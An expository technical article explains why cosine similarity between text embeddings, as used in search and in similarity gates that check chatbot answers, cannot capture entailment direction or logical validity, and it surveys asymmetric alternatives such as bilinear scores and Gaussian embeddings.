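# Why symmetric similarity scores fail to capture entailment, direction and logical validity

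## Embeddings, cosine similarity, entailment and validity

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes to represent a piece of text. Embedding models place texts with similar meanings near one another, and the usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Search engines use it to rank documents, and developers of AI systems use it to check output. In one such check, a similarity gate, a program embeds a chatbot's answer and the document it should be based on, computes the cosine similarity between them, and accepts the answer if the result exceeds a fixed threshold.

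A gate based on cosine similarity suits questions of subject matter, such as whether two customer complaints describe the same fault. Many checks on AI output instead ask whether one text follows from another, and there are two reasons to doubt that cosine similarity can answer this. First, the cosine of A and B equals the cosine of B and A, but B may follow from A without A following from B. Second, embeddings tend to track wording and topic more closely than they track the conditions under which a sentence would be true. People often confuse these two problems, but fixing one would not fix the other.

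### From text to vector

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all current embedding models start with a pretrained language model, add a step that merges its output into a single vector, and train the result further on pairs of texts. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Google model in enough detail to show how it turns a sentence into a vector.

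The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector of 512 numbers for each. These vectors pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each layer revises every token's vector using all the others, so "patient" gets different vectors in "the nurse gave the patient morphine" and "the nurse was patient". After the last layer, the model averages the token vectors (mean pooling), converts the average into 768 numbers and rescales the result to length 1. The output has 768 numbers whether the text is four words or four pages long.

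Averaging preserves information about word order because the layers have already worked each token's position and neighbours into its vector. Other ways to pool include keeping only the first or last token's vector, or learning how much weight to give each token. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports a comparison for the model's predecessor in which the plain average did best.

To compare two finished vectors u and v, a program computes

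cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take two dimensions instead of 768, with u = (4, 3) and v = (3, 4). The products sum to 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling v to (6, 8) changes nothing, because the length in the denominator doubles too. The vector (−3, 4) stands at a right angle to u and gives 0; (−4, −3) points the opposite way and gives −1. Exchanging u and v only exchanges the factors in each product, so the result stays at 0.96.

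Cosine similarity first became attractive because it ignores vector length. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces it to document retrieval in the 1970s, when vectors held word counts and a long document would otherwise have looked unlike a short one on the same subject.

### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

A bi-encoder is a model that embeds each text separately. It computes the vector for "The nurse gave the patient morphine" without using the second sentence, and the comparison can't use any information that the vector's 768 numbers leave out. A cross-encoder takes both texts together, in order, and outputs a score. Its layers can relate "morphine" in one text directly to "painkiller" in the other.

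Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, which popularized transformer bi-encoders, measured how much accuracy is lost by encoding two texts separately. They used arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When the training data covered all three topics, the bi-encoder's scores agreed with human ratings almost as well as a cross-encoder's. When one topic was held back for testing, the bi-encoder's rank correlation with human ratings was about seven points lower than the cross-encoder's. They attributed this gap to the cross-encoder's ability to compare the two arguments word by word, whereas the bi-encoder has to place each argument from an unfamiliar topic in the vector space without seeing the other.

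Cross-encoders, however, require far more computation than bi-encoders. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder must process 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Their bi-encoder embedded the same sentences in about 5 seconds and computed all the cosines in roughly a hundredth of a second. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) points out that developers also can't run a cross-encoder in advance, because it needs both texts at once. They can store embeddings for years, at around three kilobytes per text for 768 numbers at 32-bit precision.

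The other alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to read a text and decide whether it passes a test. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared similar options by running ten large language models and 26 embedding models on the same 37 tasks. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.6 overall and cost $154 for one pass, while the best embedding model averaged 77.2 and cost 11 cents. The language model led by 8.5 points on retrieval, with most of that lead coming from tasks that call for reasoning. On identical hardware, the two open language models timed in the study processed text 2.5 to 736 times more slowly than the embedding models. The differences in cost and speed give a developer who must check millions of outputs a day an obvious reason to use cosine similarity rather than run a second large model to check the first.

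### Entailment and the things that resemble it

Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. A contradicts B if B must be false whenever A is true. If B could be either true or false when A is true, the pair is neutral. Suppose A is "The nurse gave the patient morphine" and every sentence below concerns the same nurse, patient and occasion.

| Text B | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|
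| The nurse gave the patient a painkiller | entailment | neutral |
| The nurse did not give the patient morphine | contradiction | contradiction |
| Morphine is used in hospitals | neutral | neutral |
| The patient was in pain | neutral | neutral |

A symmetric score (any score that stays the same when the texts are swapped) cannot handle the painkiller sentence. A entails B because morphine is a painkiller, but B does not entail A because the painkiller might have been ibuprofen. *Entailment direction* means which text entails the other when only one does. A symmetric score could in principle capture contradiction perfectly, because if A rules out B, then B rules out A. Where cosines fail on the negated sentence, the problem is in the embeddings, which may give two sentences similar vectors because they share nearly all their words.

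"Morphine is used in hospitals" is true and on topic, but it does not follow from A, because the nurse could have been visiting a house. "The patient was in pain" does not follow either, though A makes it plausible given what people know about the world. The pain may well have led the nurse to give the morphine, but not the reverse, since the pain came first. Causation therefore has a direction, as entailment does, but it is a different relation. Pain can cause a nurse to give morphine without entailing it, because some patients in pain receive nothing.

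An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All antibiotics are painkillers; the nurse gave the patient an antibiotic; so the nurse gave the patient a painkiller" is valid, although its first premise is false. "Morphine is a painkiller; the nurse gave the patient a painkiller; so the nurse gave the patient morphine" is invalid, although its three statements are plausible and may all be true. A reader who checks only whether each statement is plausible will accept the invalid argument and reject the valid one.

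### The benchmark datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling an ordered pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman did the same for ten genres of speech and writing, from telephone calls to government reports, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017),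 collecting 433,000 pairs, known as MultiNLI or MNLI.

Entailment in these datasets is looser than in logic. Workers were told to draw on "what you know about the world", so a label can reflect what is plausible rather than what strictly follows. All five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues had relabelled. Labels also depend on whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. A boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both sentences describe the same boat and the same sinking. Both sentences were tied to a single photo to limit this ambiguity.

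SICK is smaller, at about 10,000 pairs, but especially useful here because it records both similarity and entailment for each pair. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) had ten people judge each pair, five in each order. They rated how related the two meanings were, from 1 to 5, and chose an entailment label. The published relatedness score averages all ten ratings, so it has no direction.

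### How training turns entailment into closeness

Developers now use cosines from models trained on these datasets. Reimers and Gurevych trained theirs on SNLI and MNLI by passing the two vectors, in order, to a small classifier that predicted the label. The classifier could in principle use the order, but for similarity scoring they dropped the classifier and compared the vectors by cosine. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains that both halves of their network share the same weights because textual similarity "is a symmetric relationship".

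Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, put the cosine into the training itself. Their method is contrastive, which means that it rewards a model for placing a text closer to its partner than to other texts. The premise serves as the anchor a, the entailed sentence as the positive p, and the contradicting sentence as a "hard negative" n, one that is difficult to tell from a match. With a single negative, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

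loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) + exp(cos(a, n)/τ) ) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences count. Let τ be 0.1. If the entailed sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with the premise and the contradiction 0.6, the loss is about 0.13. If the two cosines change places, it rises to about 2.13, and training adjusts the model to pull the entailed sentence in and push the contradiction away. The full version adds the sentences belonging to other premises in the same training batch as further negatives.

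So a high cosine comes to indicate entailment, among other things. But the entailed pair enters the numerator only through cos(a, p), which doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. If the painkiller sentence were the premise and the morphine sentence the hypothesis, the cosine would be the same, but annotators would label the pair neutral.

Gao and colleagues tested their models by how well the cosines ranked sentence pairs in the order of human similarity ratings. Training with entailment pairs as positives gave a correlation of 84.9 out of 100, and adding contradictions as hard negatives raised it to 86.2. Training with contradictions as the positives still gave 77.6. Some of that score surely comes from the language model they started with. The rest is easiest to explain if contradicting sentences mostly share a topic and the ratings mostly depend on whether the topic is shared.

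Many NLI contradictions used as hard negatives teach a model little about what "not" does. The sentences about the pets on the couch and the dogs in the field, for example, share hardly any words, so the model can separate them by vocabulary alone. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) therefore describes training on purpose-made negatives that share many words with the original sentence but have the opposite meaning, like the negated morphine sentence.

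The general recipe is still in use. Zhang and colleagues list SNLI and MNLI among the standard training sets and classify inference as a symmetric task, in which both texts count equally. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) likewise classifies Chinese inference data as textual similarity. EmbeddingGemma 2 is trained partly with a contrastive loss that uses cosines and hard negatives. It also adds different prefixes to search queries and documents, so the same text can have two vectors depending on its role, but the cosine between any two vectors is still symmetric.

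### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

A monitor is an automatic check that reads an AI system's inputs, reasoning or outputs and flags problems. Suppose a monitor flags every answer whose cosine similarity with its source falls below a threshold. Four supported answers have cosines of 0.94, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.82, and three unsupported ones have 0.93, 0.70 and 0.55. The unsupported answer at 0.93 is a negated sentence. A threshold of 0.80 catches the other two unsupported answers and flags no supported ones, so its false positive rate (the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged) is zero. Raising the threshold to 0.90 catches no more unsupported answers but flags two supported ones, a false positive rate of 50%. A threshold above 0.93 catches the negated sentence but also flags three of the four supported answers.

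AUROC measures how well a score separates the groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here an unsupported answer, scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen negative one. The unsupported answer has the lower cosine in nine of the twelve pairings of an unsupported answer with a supported one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rate supported answers as more suspicious than unsupported ones, as would happen if most of the unsupported answers were near-copies of the source with a "not" added.

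A respectable AUROC does not provide a threshold that works in deployment. Schechter Vera and colleagues added small penalties to EmbeddingGemma 2's training to make its absolute scores more stable for this kind of use. Benchmarks often avoid this problem by using the threshold that performs best on the test set. El Assadi and colleagues followed this standard convention when they scored entailment by cosine, but a threshold can't be chosen this way for answers that have not arrived yet.

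The SICK dataset lets us test similarity under the most favourable conditions, with human relatedness ratings in place of the cosine. If we flag every test pair rated below 4 as lacking entailment, we wrongly flag 66 of the 1,404 entailments, a false positive rate under 5%. Of the 3,502 pairs without entailment, 483 get through, or 14%. Many of the others were easy to catch because Marelli and colleagues had deliberately included pairs of unrelated sentences. More than a quarter of the 1,821 pairs that pass are not entailments, and 157 are contradictions. An embedding model that reproduced the human ratings exactly would let through the same 483 pairs.

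## What symmetry rules out and what it leaves open

Like SICK's averaged ratings, a symmetric score can't record which of two sentences entails the other. We can work out the consequences without running a model.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a test set consists of one-way entailments, with each pair of sentences listed in both orders. The morphine sentence followed by the painkiller sentence is a positive item, and the reverse order is a negative item. Let s be a symmetric score, so that s(A, B) = s(B, A).

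If we accept every item that scores at or above a threshold, we accept or reject both items made from the same sentences, because they have the same score. Either way, we classify exactly one of them correctly, so accuracy is 50% wherever we set the threshold.

AUROC is also exactly 0.5. If two sentence pairs have scores x and y, comparing the first pair's positive item with the second pair's negative item compares x with y, and comparing the second pair's positive item with the first pair's negative item compares y with x. If one comparison comes out right, the other comes out wrong, and a tie counts as half in both. A positive item always ties with its own reversal. The average over all comparisons is therefore one half.

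Most test sets contain other items too. If a fraction r of the items belong to such reversed pairs, a symmetric score gets half of those right and at best all of the rest:

accuracy ≤ (1 − r) + r/2 = 1 − r/2

The bound is 0.9 when r = 0.2 and 0.5 when r = 1. It doesn't depend on using a single threshold. A rule that accepts only a middle band of scores, or a neural network that takes ten symmetric scores as input, still gives both orders the same answer.

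A symmetric score can have a high AUROC even though it contains no information about direction. Suppose a set has 500 positive and 500 negative items, including 100 reversed pairs with one positive and one negative item each. A symmetric score could put the other 400 positives at the top, the other 400 negatives at the bottom and the reversed pairs in between. Only 4% of the comparisons would then involve two items from reversed pairs, and the score would get half of those wrong, for an AUROC of 0.98.

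In *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested cosine similarity on a large network of scientific citations. Given a source paper, cosine similarity rated a paper it cited above a randomly sampled one it did not cite about 93% of the time. In identifying which of the two papers cited the other, its accuracy was 0.5000 in every run.

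### When the ceiling matters

In monitoring, it is usually clear which text is the premise. A gate that checks a chatbot's answer against a source document always treats the source as the premise, and it never has to judge the pair in reverse. Symmetry then does harm only where converse errors occur, in which the answer entails the source but the source does not entail the answer. For example, if the source mentions a painkiller and the chatbot answers "morphine", the answer adds a detail that the source doesn't support.

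A symmetric score could be perfect if chatbots never made converse errors. For example, a score of 1 whenever either text entails the other, and 0 otherwise, is symmetric and makes no mistakes on answers without converse errors. But it accepts every converse error that does appear. A symmetric score could reject these errors and still accept the matching entailments only if no pair of texts ever appeared in both orders. How much symmetry matters in practice therefore depends on how often answers are more specific than their sources, which a developer can estimate by reading a sample of failures.

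Negation is a separate problem because contradiction, like equivalence, is symmetric. Researchers have repeatedly measured gates treating an instruction and its negation as the same, and an ordered score computed from the same embeddings could easily repeat the mistake.

### A similarity measure built from logic

A similarity score can be unaffected by wording and still be symmetric. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) defines a similarity between arguments that depends only on their logical content. It defines an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so the measure presupposes validity and can't test for it. The similarity of two arguments is a weighted average of two overlaps, one between their premises and one between the logical consequences of their conclusions. Each is a Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items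 two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

In their worked example, one argument concludes that Susan is the shortest sibling (call this p). The other concludes that Susan is the shortest sibling and the only one with blond hair ("p and q"). The first conclusion has one consequence on their list, p. The second has four: p, q, "p or q" and "p and q". The two sets share one of four items, so the overlap is 1/4. The second conclusion entails the first but not vice versa, yet the overlap is 1/4 in either order. The arguments also share three of their five distinct premises. With premises and conclusions weighted equally, the arguments' similarity is 0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.425.

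Heldring and Torres prove that the similarity is 1 exactly when two arguments are equivalent, meaning that their premises match up to logical equivalence and so do their conclusions. A score below 1 doesn't show whether one-way entailment holds. Their lists of consequences leave out any that bring in something the conclusion doesn't depend on, so the list for p contains only p, and the list for "p or q" contains only "p or q". The overlap is 0, although p entails "p or q". Neither "p and q" nor "p and r" entails the other, but they share p out of seven distinct consequences and score 1/7. No threshold can therefore accept the entailment and reject the other pair.

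The information about direction is available at an earlier step. To decide whether two statements are equivalent, Heldring and Torres run an entailment model on the pair in both orders, testing whether each statement entails the other. The overlap discards the difference between the two results. This loss seems to do little harm when the aim is to group arguments. On 1,137 arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies, all five types of classifier they tried did better with logical embeddings than with any of five standard text embeddings.

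A program can use a symmetric test of equivalence to detect one-way entailment if it combines the texts first. A entails B exactly when "A and B" is equivalent to A, because B then adds nothing. The test has no direction, so the direction comes from which text the program compares with the combination. For p and "p or q", the combination is "p and (p or q)", which has an overlap of 1 with p and 0 with "p or q", so p entails "p or q" and not the reverse. This works only if the score gives its highest value to equivalent texts and no others.

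### How conjunctions crowd the vectors together

A cosine gate with a threshold below 1 accepts one-way entailments as well as equivalent texts. Sentences joined by "and" then cause a different problem. The argument is purely geometric and doesn't depend on any particular embedding model.

Let C be the sentence "A and B". C entails A, and C entails B. If the gate accepts every entailment at a threshold t, then cos(C, A) and cos(C, B) are both at least t, so the vectors of A and B each lie within an angle of arccos t of C's vector. As You explains, the angle between two vectors is a distance along the surface of a sphere, and distances obey the triangle inequality: going from A to B directly can't be longer than going by way of C. The angle between A and B is therefore at most 2 arccos t, and for any t from 0 to 1

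cos(A, B) ≥ cos(2 arccos t) = 2t² − 1

At t = 0.9, A and B are each within about 26 degrees of C, so they are within about 52 degrees of each other and have a cosine of at least 0.62. This minimum applies even if A and B are unrelated, such as the morphine sentence and "The Danube flows through Vienna". It rises to about 0.81 at t = 0.95 and falls to 0.28 at t = 0.8.

Longer documents tighten the constraint. Suppose that C is a document making n separate claims and that the gate accepts each of them. Scale all the vectors to length 1. The products of C's vector with the n claim vectors add up to at least nt, so the sum of the claim vectors has a length of at least nt. The square of that length is n + n(n − 1)m, where m is the average cosine between different claims. It follows that

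m ≥ (nt² − 1)/(n − 1)

For two claims, this is the earlier bound. For ten claims at t = 0.9, the average cosine between them must be at least 0.79, whatever they are about. If the ten claim vectors were instead at right angles to one another, no document vector could have a cosine above 0.32 with all ten.

An embedding model could give unrelated sentences a cosine of 0.79, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would still reject them. But the model would then have to fit every difference in subject matter into a narrow range of angles. The alternatives are to lower the threshold or to reject some answers that the document supports.

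### Putting the order back

Psychologists discussed the limits of symmetric similarity long before sentence embeddings existed. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) gave 69 Israeli students pairs of countries and asked which order they preferred for comparing them. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. For all 21 pairs, most students made the less prominent country the subject of the sentence. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. Tversky concluded that symmetry can't be a universal principle of similarity, though he thought it held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in others.

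He proposed treating each object as a set of features and computing

S(a, b) = shared / (shared + α × only in a + β × only in b)

where "shared" measures the features that a and b have in common, and α and β are weights. With both weights at 1, this is the Jaccard overlap. With α = 1 and β = 0, it is the share of a's features that b also has, which depends on the order.

We can apply the second version to the conclusions about Susan by using their logical consequences as the features. The longer conclusion has the shorter one's only consequence, so S(shorter, longer) = 1. The shorter conclusion has one of the longer one's four, so S(longer, shorter) = 1/4. If the lists contained every consequence, S(a, b) would equal 1 exactly when b entails a. The asymmetry in Tversky's experiments comes from how prominent the countries are, so his results don't suggest that human similarity ratings track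 entailment. But his formula still applies, because changing its weights makes a symmetric score depend on the order of the items.

The equivalent step for embeddings is to give each text two vectors, one for when it is the premise and one for when it is the hypothesis. A source map f produces the premise vector, and a target map g produces the hypothesis vector. The score for "A entails B" is f(A) · g(B), which can differ from the score for the reverse, f(B) · g(A). Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, point out that word2vec, an early method for embedding words, already learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. They used both vectors to model which of two words more readily brings the other to mind.

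A bilinear score, uᵀMv, does the same job with one vector per text and a matrix M between them. Suppose the morphine sentence has the vector u = (1, 0) and the painkiller sentence has v = (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Then uᵀMv = 1.4 and vᵀMu = 0.2. Any such matrix splits into a symmetric part, which contributes the same amount in both orders (here 0.8), and an antisymmetric part, whose contribution changes sign when the texts are swapped (here from 0.6 to −0.6). Only the antisymmetric part makes the score depend on order, and in a diagonal matrix that part is zero. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025) gives the example of DistMult, a model for databases of facts that uses diagonal matrices to save parameters and so has to treat every relation as symmetric.

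If f and g both produce vectors of length 1, then f(A) · g(B) is a cosine, but the score still depends on the order of A and B. The ceiling of 1 − r/2 applies when a program uses one vector per text and compares the vectors by cosine. A developer could avoid this ceiling with EmbeddingGemma 2, which has different prefixes for queries and documents, by embedding the premise as a query and the hypothesis as a document. But Google chose those prefixes for search, and there is no particular reason to expect the resulting order to match entailment.

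### Which relations fit into vectors

*What relations are reliably embeddable in Euclidean space?* (Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta, 2019) works out what ordered comparisons can represent. It treats a relation as a directed graph, with a point for each item and an arrow from u to v if the relation holds from u to v. An embedding represents the graph if a threshold separates the pairs with an arrow from those without one.

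The simplest embedding Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta consider gives each item one vector and uses a fixed shift z. An arrow runs from u to v if u's vector plus z lands within a threshold distance of v's vector. This embedding can't represent a cycle of three or more items, such as rock, scissors and paper, where each beats the next. If all items have the same threshold, every arrow requires a step partly in the direction of z, but the steps around a cycle add up to zero, so they can't all go that way. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta prove that giving each item its own threshold doesn't help. They also prove that one vector per item and a fixed shift are enough to represent every directed graph without cycles.

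If A entails B, B entails C and C entails A, then all three are equivalent, and we can merge them into one item. Once we have merged all such groups, no cycles remain, so a single map with a shift can represent any finite list of one-way entailments.

Separate source and target maps can represent any directed graph, including one with cycles. The proof starts from a table with a 1 in row u and column v if there is an arrow from u to v, and a 0 otherwise. A standard factorisation turns the table into source vectors and target vectors whose dot products equal its entries. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 leaves the zeros at zero and keeps the other products positive, so a threshold still separates arrows from non-arrows. This takes as many dimensions as the rank of the table, which is at most the number of items.

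These theorems show that suitable vectors exist for a fixed list of items. They don't show that a model can learn to compute such vectors for sentences not in its training data, or that 768 dimensions are enough. If none of n items has more than D arrows in or out, the number of dimensions need only grow in proportion to D² log n. This bound isn't much use for entailment, because a sentence like "Something happened" follows from a vast number of others, so D is very large. If arrows are placed at random between a constant share of the pairs, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as n/log n, which is almost as fast as n. Entailment is far from random, so it could need far fewer dimensions, but these results don't settle whether it does.

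Huang and colleagues tested how much direction they could recover from existing embeddings. They left Sentence-BERT's vectors unchanged and trained a source map, a target map and a Bregman divergence to compare the maps' outputs. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex (bowl-shaped) function at one point lies above its tangent drawn at another. For x², the divergence between 1 and 2 is 1 in both orders, but for x³ it is 4 from 2 to 1 and 5 from 1 to 2. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the convex function.

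On entailed pairs from SNLI, the trained comparison scored the annotated order above its reverse 83% of the time. An ordinary neural network that took both vectors as input reached 87%. On SICK the figures were 65% and 67%. Frozen sentence embeddings therefore contain some information about direction that cosine similarity discards. However, some of the accuracy on SNLI may come from telling its photo captions apart from its crowdworkers' sentences, without comparing what the two mean.

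An asymmetric formula was not enough by itself. On HyperLex, a set of word pairs such as "celery" and "food", a version that passed both words through one shared map scored the correct order higher only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A version with separate maps reached 73%. When Huang and colleagues removed the training penalty for scoring the reversed order higher, direction accuracy on SNLI fell from 88% to 70% in the same trials. Researchers have also trained order, box and Gaussian embeddings, which build the direction of entailment into their geometry.

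### Hyperbolic space and the length of vectors

Some developers use hyperbolic space, where room grows so quickly with distance from the centre that large hierarchies fit into few dimensions. A model trained there can place general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of software that uses cosine thresholds, Frias (2026) found one pipeline that projected ordinary embeddings of length 1 into hyperbolic space and ranked them by hyperbolic distance. He proves that the projection can't change any ranking.

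The projection moves each vector along its own direction to a distance from the centre that depends only on its original length. Vectors of length 1 all land at the same distance, so none is more central than another. The hyperbolic distance between two of them then depends only on the straight-line distance between the original vectors, √(2 − 2cos(u, v)), so a higher cosine always gives a smaller hyperbolic distance. At the standard curvature, a cosine of 0.9 gives a hyperbolic distance of about 1.48, and a cosine of 0.8 gives about 1.96. Frias checked the result on 400 vectors and found that cosine and hyperbolic distance gave identical rankings. In a survey of about 60 code repositories, he found that most of those using such projections trained their representations in hyperbolic space, which is a legitimate use.

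Training in hyperbolic space doesn't supply direction either if the final score is a distance, because distances are symmetric. In Huang and colleagues' citation test, a hyperbolic baseline ranked papers slightly better than cosine did but scored exactly 0.5000 on direction. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) includes a hyperbolic model that uses plain distance for similarity and, for entailment, multiplies the distance by a term that depends on the difference between the two vectors' lengths. Another of its comparison models multiplies cosine similarity by the difference in length. If the cosine is 0.8 and the lengths are 5 and 3, the score is 1.6 in one order and −1.6 in the other. You notes that an embedding's length often reflects how informative or certain it is, which could help to tell a specific statement from a general one. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes that information.

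### When the cosine itself is arbitrary

The cosine between two embeddings is not always a well-defined property of the trained model, although everything so far has assumed that it is. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for linear recommender models, which learn user and item vectors whose dot products predict what a user will choose.

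Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a viewer has the vector (2, 1). The dot products are 3 and 1, so the model predicts that the viewer will prefer the first film. The cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first number in each film's vector by 3 and divide the first number in the viewer's vector by 3, the dot products don't change, but the cosine becomes 0.8. Doing the same to the second number instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

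Whether training rules out such rescaling depends on the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, every rescaled version is an equally good solution, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one special case, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items 0. If the penalty applies to each set of vectors separately, the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but didn't test any.

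*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but argues that the problem comes from training on dot products and then comparing by cosine. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine argues that keeping them at length 1 during training rules out any such stretching. His proof has a gap, because some stretches leave every length unchanged. If the two films above are scaled to length 1, then stretched by √1.8 in the first direction and √0.2 in the second, both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine moves from 0 to 0.8. With many more items than dimensions, though, a stretch that preserves every length will rarely exist, so his conclusion should hold for most realistic models.

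Contrastive methods such as SimCSE compute cosines inside the training loss, so Steck and colleagues' objection is much weaker for the text embeddings in a typical gate than for their recommender models. Bouhsine goes further and says that the cosines of sentence embeddings trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships". That doesn't follow from his proof, which concerns whether the cosine is unique. A unique cosine can still measure shared topic, and it is the same whichever text comes first.

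## Experiments on entailment benchmarks

A cosine threshold does not account for direction, yet it does fairly well on the standard NLI datasets. In *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023) tested one with SimCSE, whose training pulls entailed sentences together. They merged the neutral and contradiction labels into "no entailment", chose the best threshold on development data, and counted every test pair above it as an entailment. This correctly classified 74.96% of pairs on SNLI, 78.18% on MNLI and 86.11% on SICK.

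Only about a third of SNLI's pairs are entailments, so a program that always answered "no entailment" would score about 67%. The cosine makes roughly a quarter fewer errors than that program. On SICK's test pairs, the same program would score 71%, and the human relatedness ratings, with a threshold of 4, would score 89%. SimCSE scores less than three points below the human ratings, so a better measure of relatedness could improve the score only a little.

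### Why the scores look respectable

Part of the accuracy comes from how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, averaged a small embedding model's cosine similarities over SNLI's test pairs and got 0.52 for entailments, 0.43 for neutral pairs and 0.30 for contradictions. Workers often contradicted a caption by changing the topic, so a measure of shared subject matter detects many contradictions. Neutral sentences stay closer to the caption and are harder to tell from entailments.

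SNLI does not test direction, because each pair appears in only one order. Suppose we added every entailed pair again in reverse and labelled the copies "no entailment", which would be correct except for the few pairs whose sentences entail each other. About a third of the original pairs are entailments, so the enlarged set would have about one entailment in every four pairs. A symmetric score treats a pair and its reverse alike, so it could get at most about three in four right, no better than a program that always answers "no entailment".

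Making the cosine a stricter test of content doesn't help it detect entailment, because an entailed sentence may leave things out. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", which omits the shirt. Adeola fine-tuned the model to give its highest cosines to texts that state the same facts. On SNLI, the gap between the average cosines of entailments and contradictions then shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. On 1,600 news summaries, the cosine between each summary and its article also became a weaker guide to experts' ratings of the summary's factual consistency, with the correlation falling from 0.21 to 0.02.

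Some of this damage is unrelated to symmetry. Adeola trained a classifier that received both vectors in order, and its accuracy at choosing among the three SNLI labels fell from 71% to 53% after the fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning removed information from the vectors. But even a symmetric score that tracked facts perfectly would only test whether two texts state the same facts, and a good summary leaves out some of the article's facts.

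### Sentences as Gaussian distributions

Yoda and colleagues built a score that can change when the two sentences are swapped. Their model, GaussCSE, represents each sentence as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean (centre) and variance (spread) in every dimension. A language model encodes the sentence as a vector, and two small output layers compute the means and variances from that vector.

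To compare two sentences, a program computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly the second distribution describes samples drawn from the first. In one dimension, with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, it is

KL(1‖2) = ½ [ log(v₂/v₁) + v₁/v₂ + (m₁ − m₂)²/v₂ − 1 ]

With more dimensions, the program adds up the results for each dimension. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit, so Yoda and colleagues convert it into a similarity, 1/(1 + KL), which is at most 1.

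Suppose the morphine sentence has mean 0 and variance 4, and the painkiller sentence has mean 1 and variance 1. The divergence from the painkiller sentence to the morphine sentence is 0.44, which gives a similarity of 0.69. In the other direction, the divergence is 1.31 and the similarity is 0.43. The second divergence is larger because many samples from the wide morphine distribution fall where the narrow painkiller distribution has almost no weight, while the wide distribution covers most samples from the narrow one. GaussCSE is trained to give the entailing sentence the wider distribution, so its score for "premise entails hypothesis" is the similarity from the hypothesis to the premise.

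The training loss extends SimCSE's. For a premise p and an entailed hypothesis h, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s(h, p)/τ) / (E + C + R) ]

where s(h, p) is the similarity from h to p and τ is the temperature. E and C add up the same exponential for all the entailed and contradicting hypotheses in the batch, each compared with p. R adds up the reversed comparisons, which put the premises in the hypothesis's place and h in the premise's. To make the loss small, the model has to score the pair higher in its proper order than in reverse. A cosine couldn't do this. The pair's own term would appear once above the line and twice below it, in E and in R, so the fraction could never exceed one half and the loss could never fall below log 2, about 0.69.

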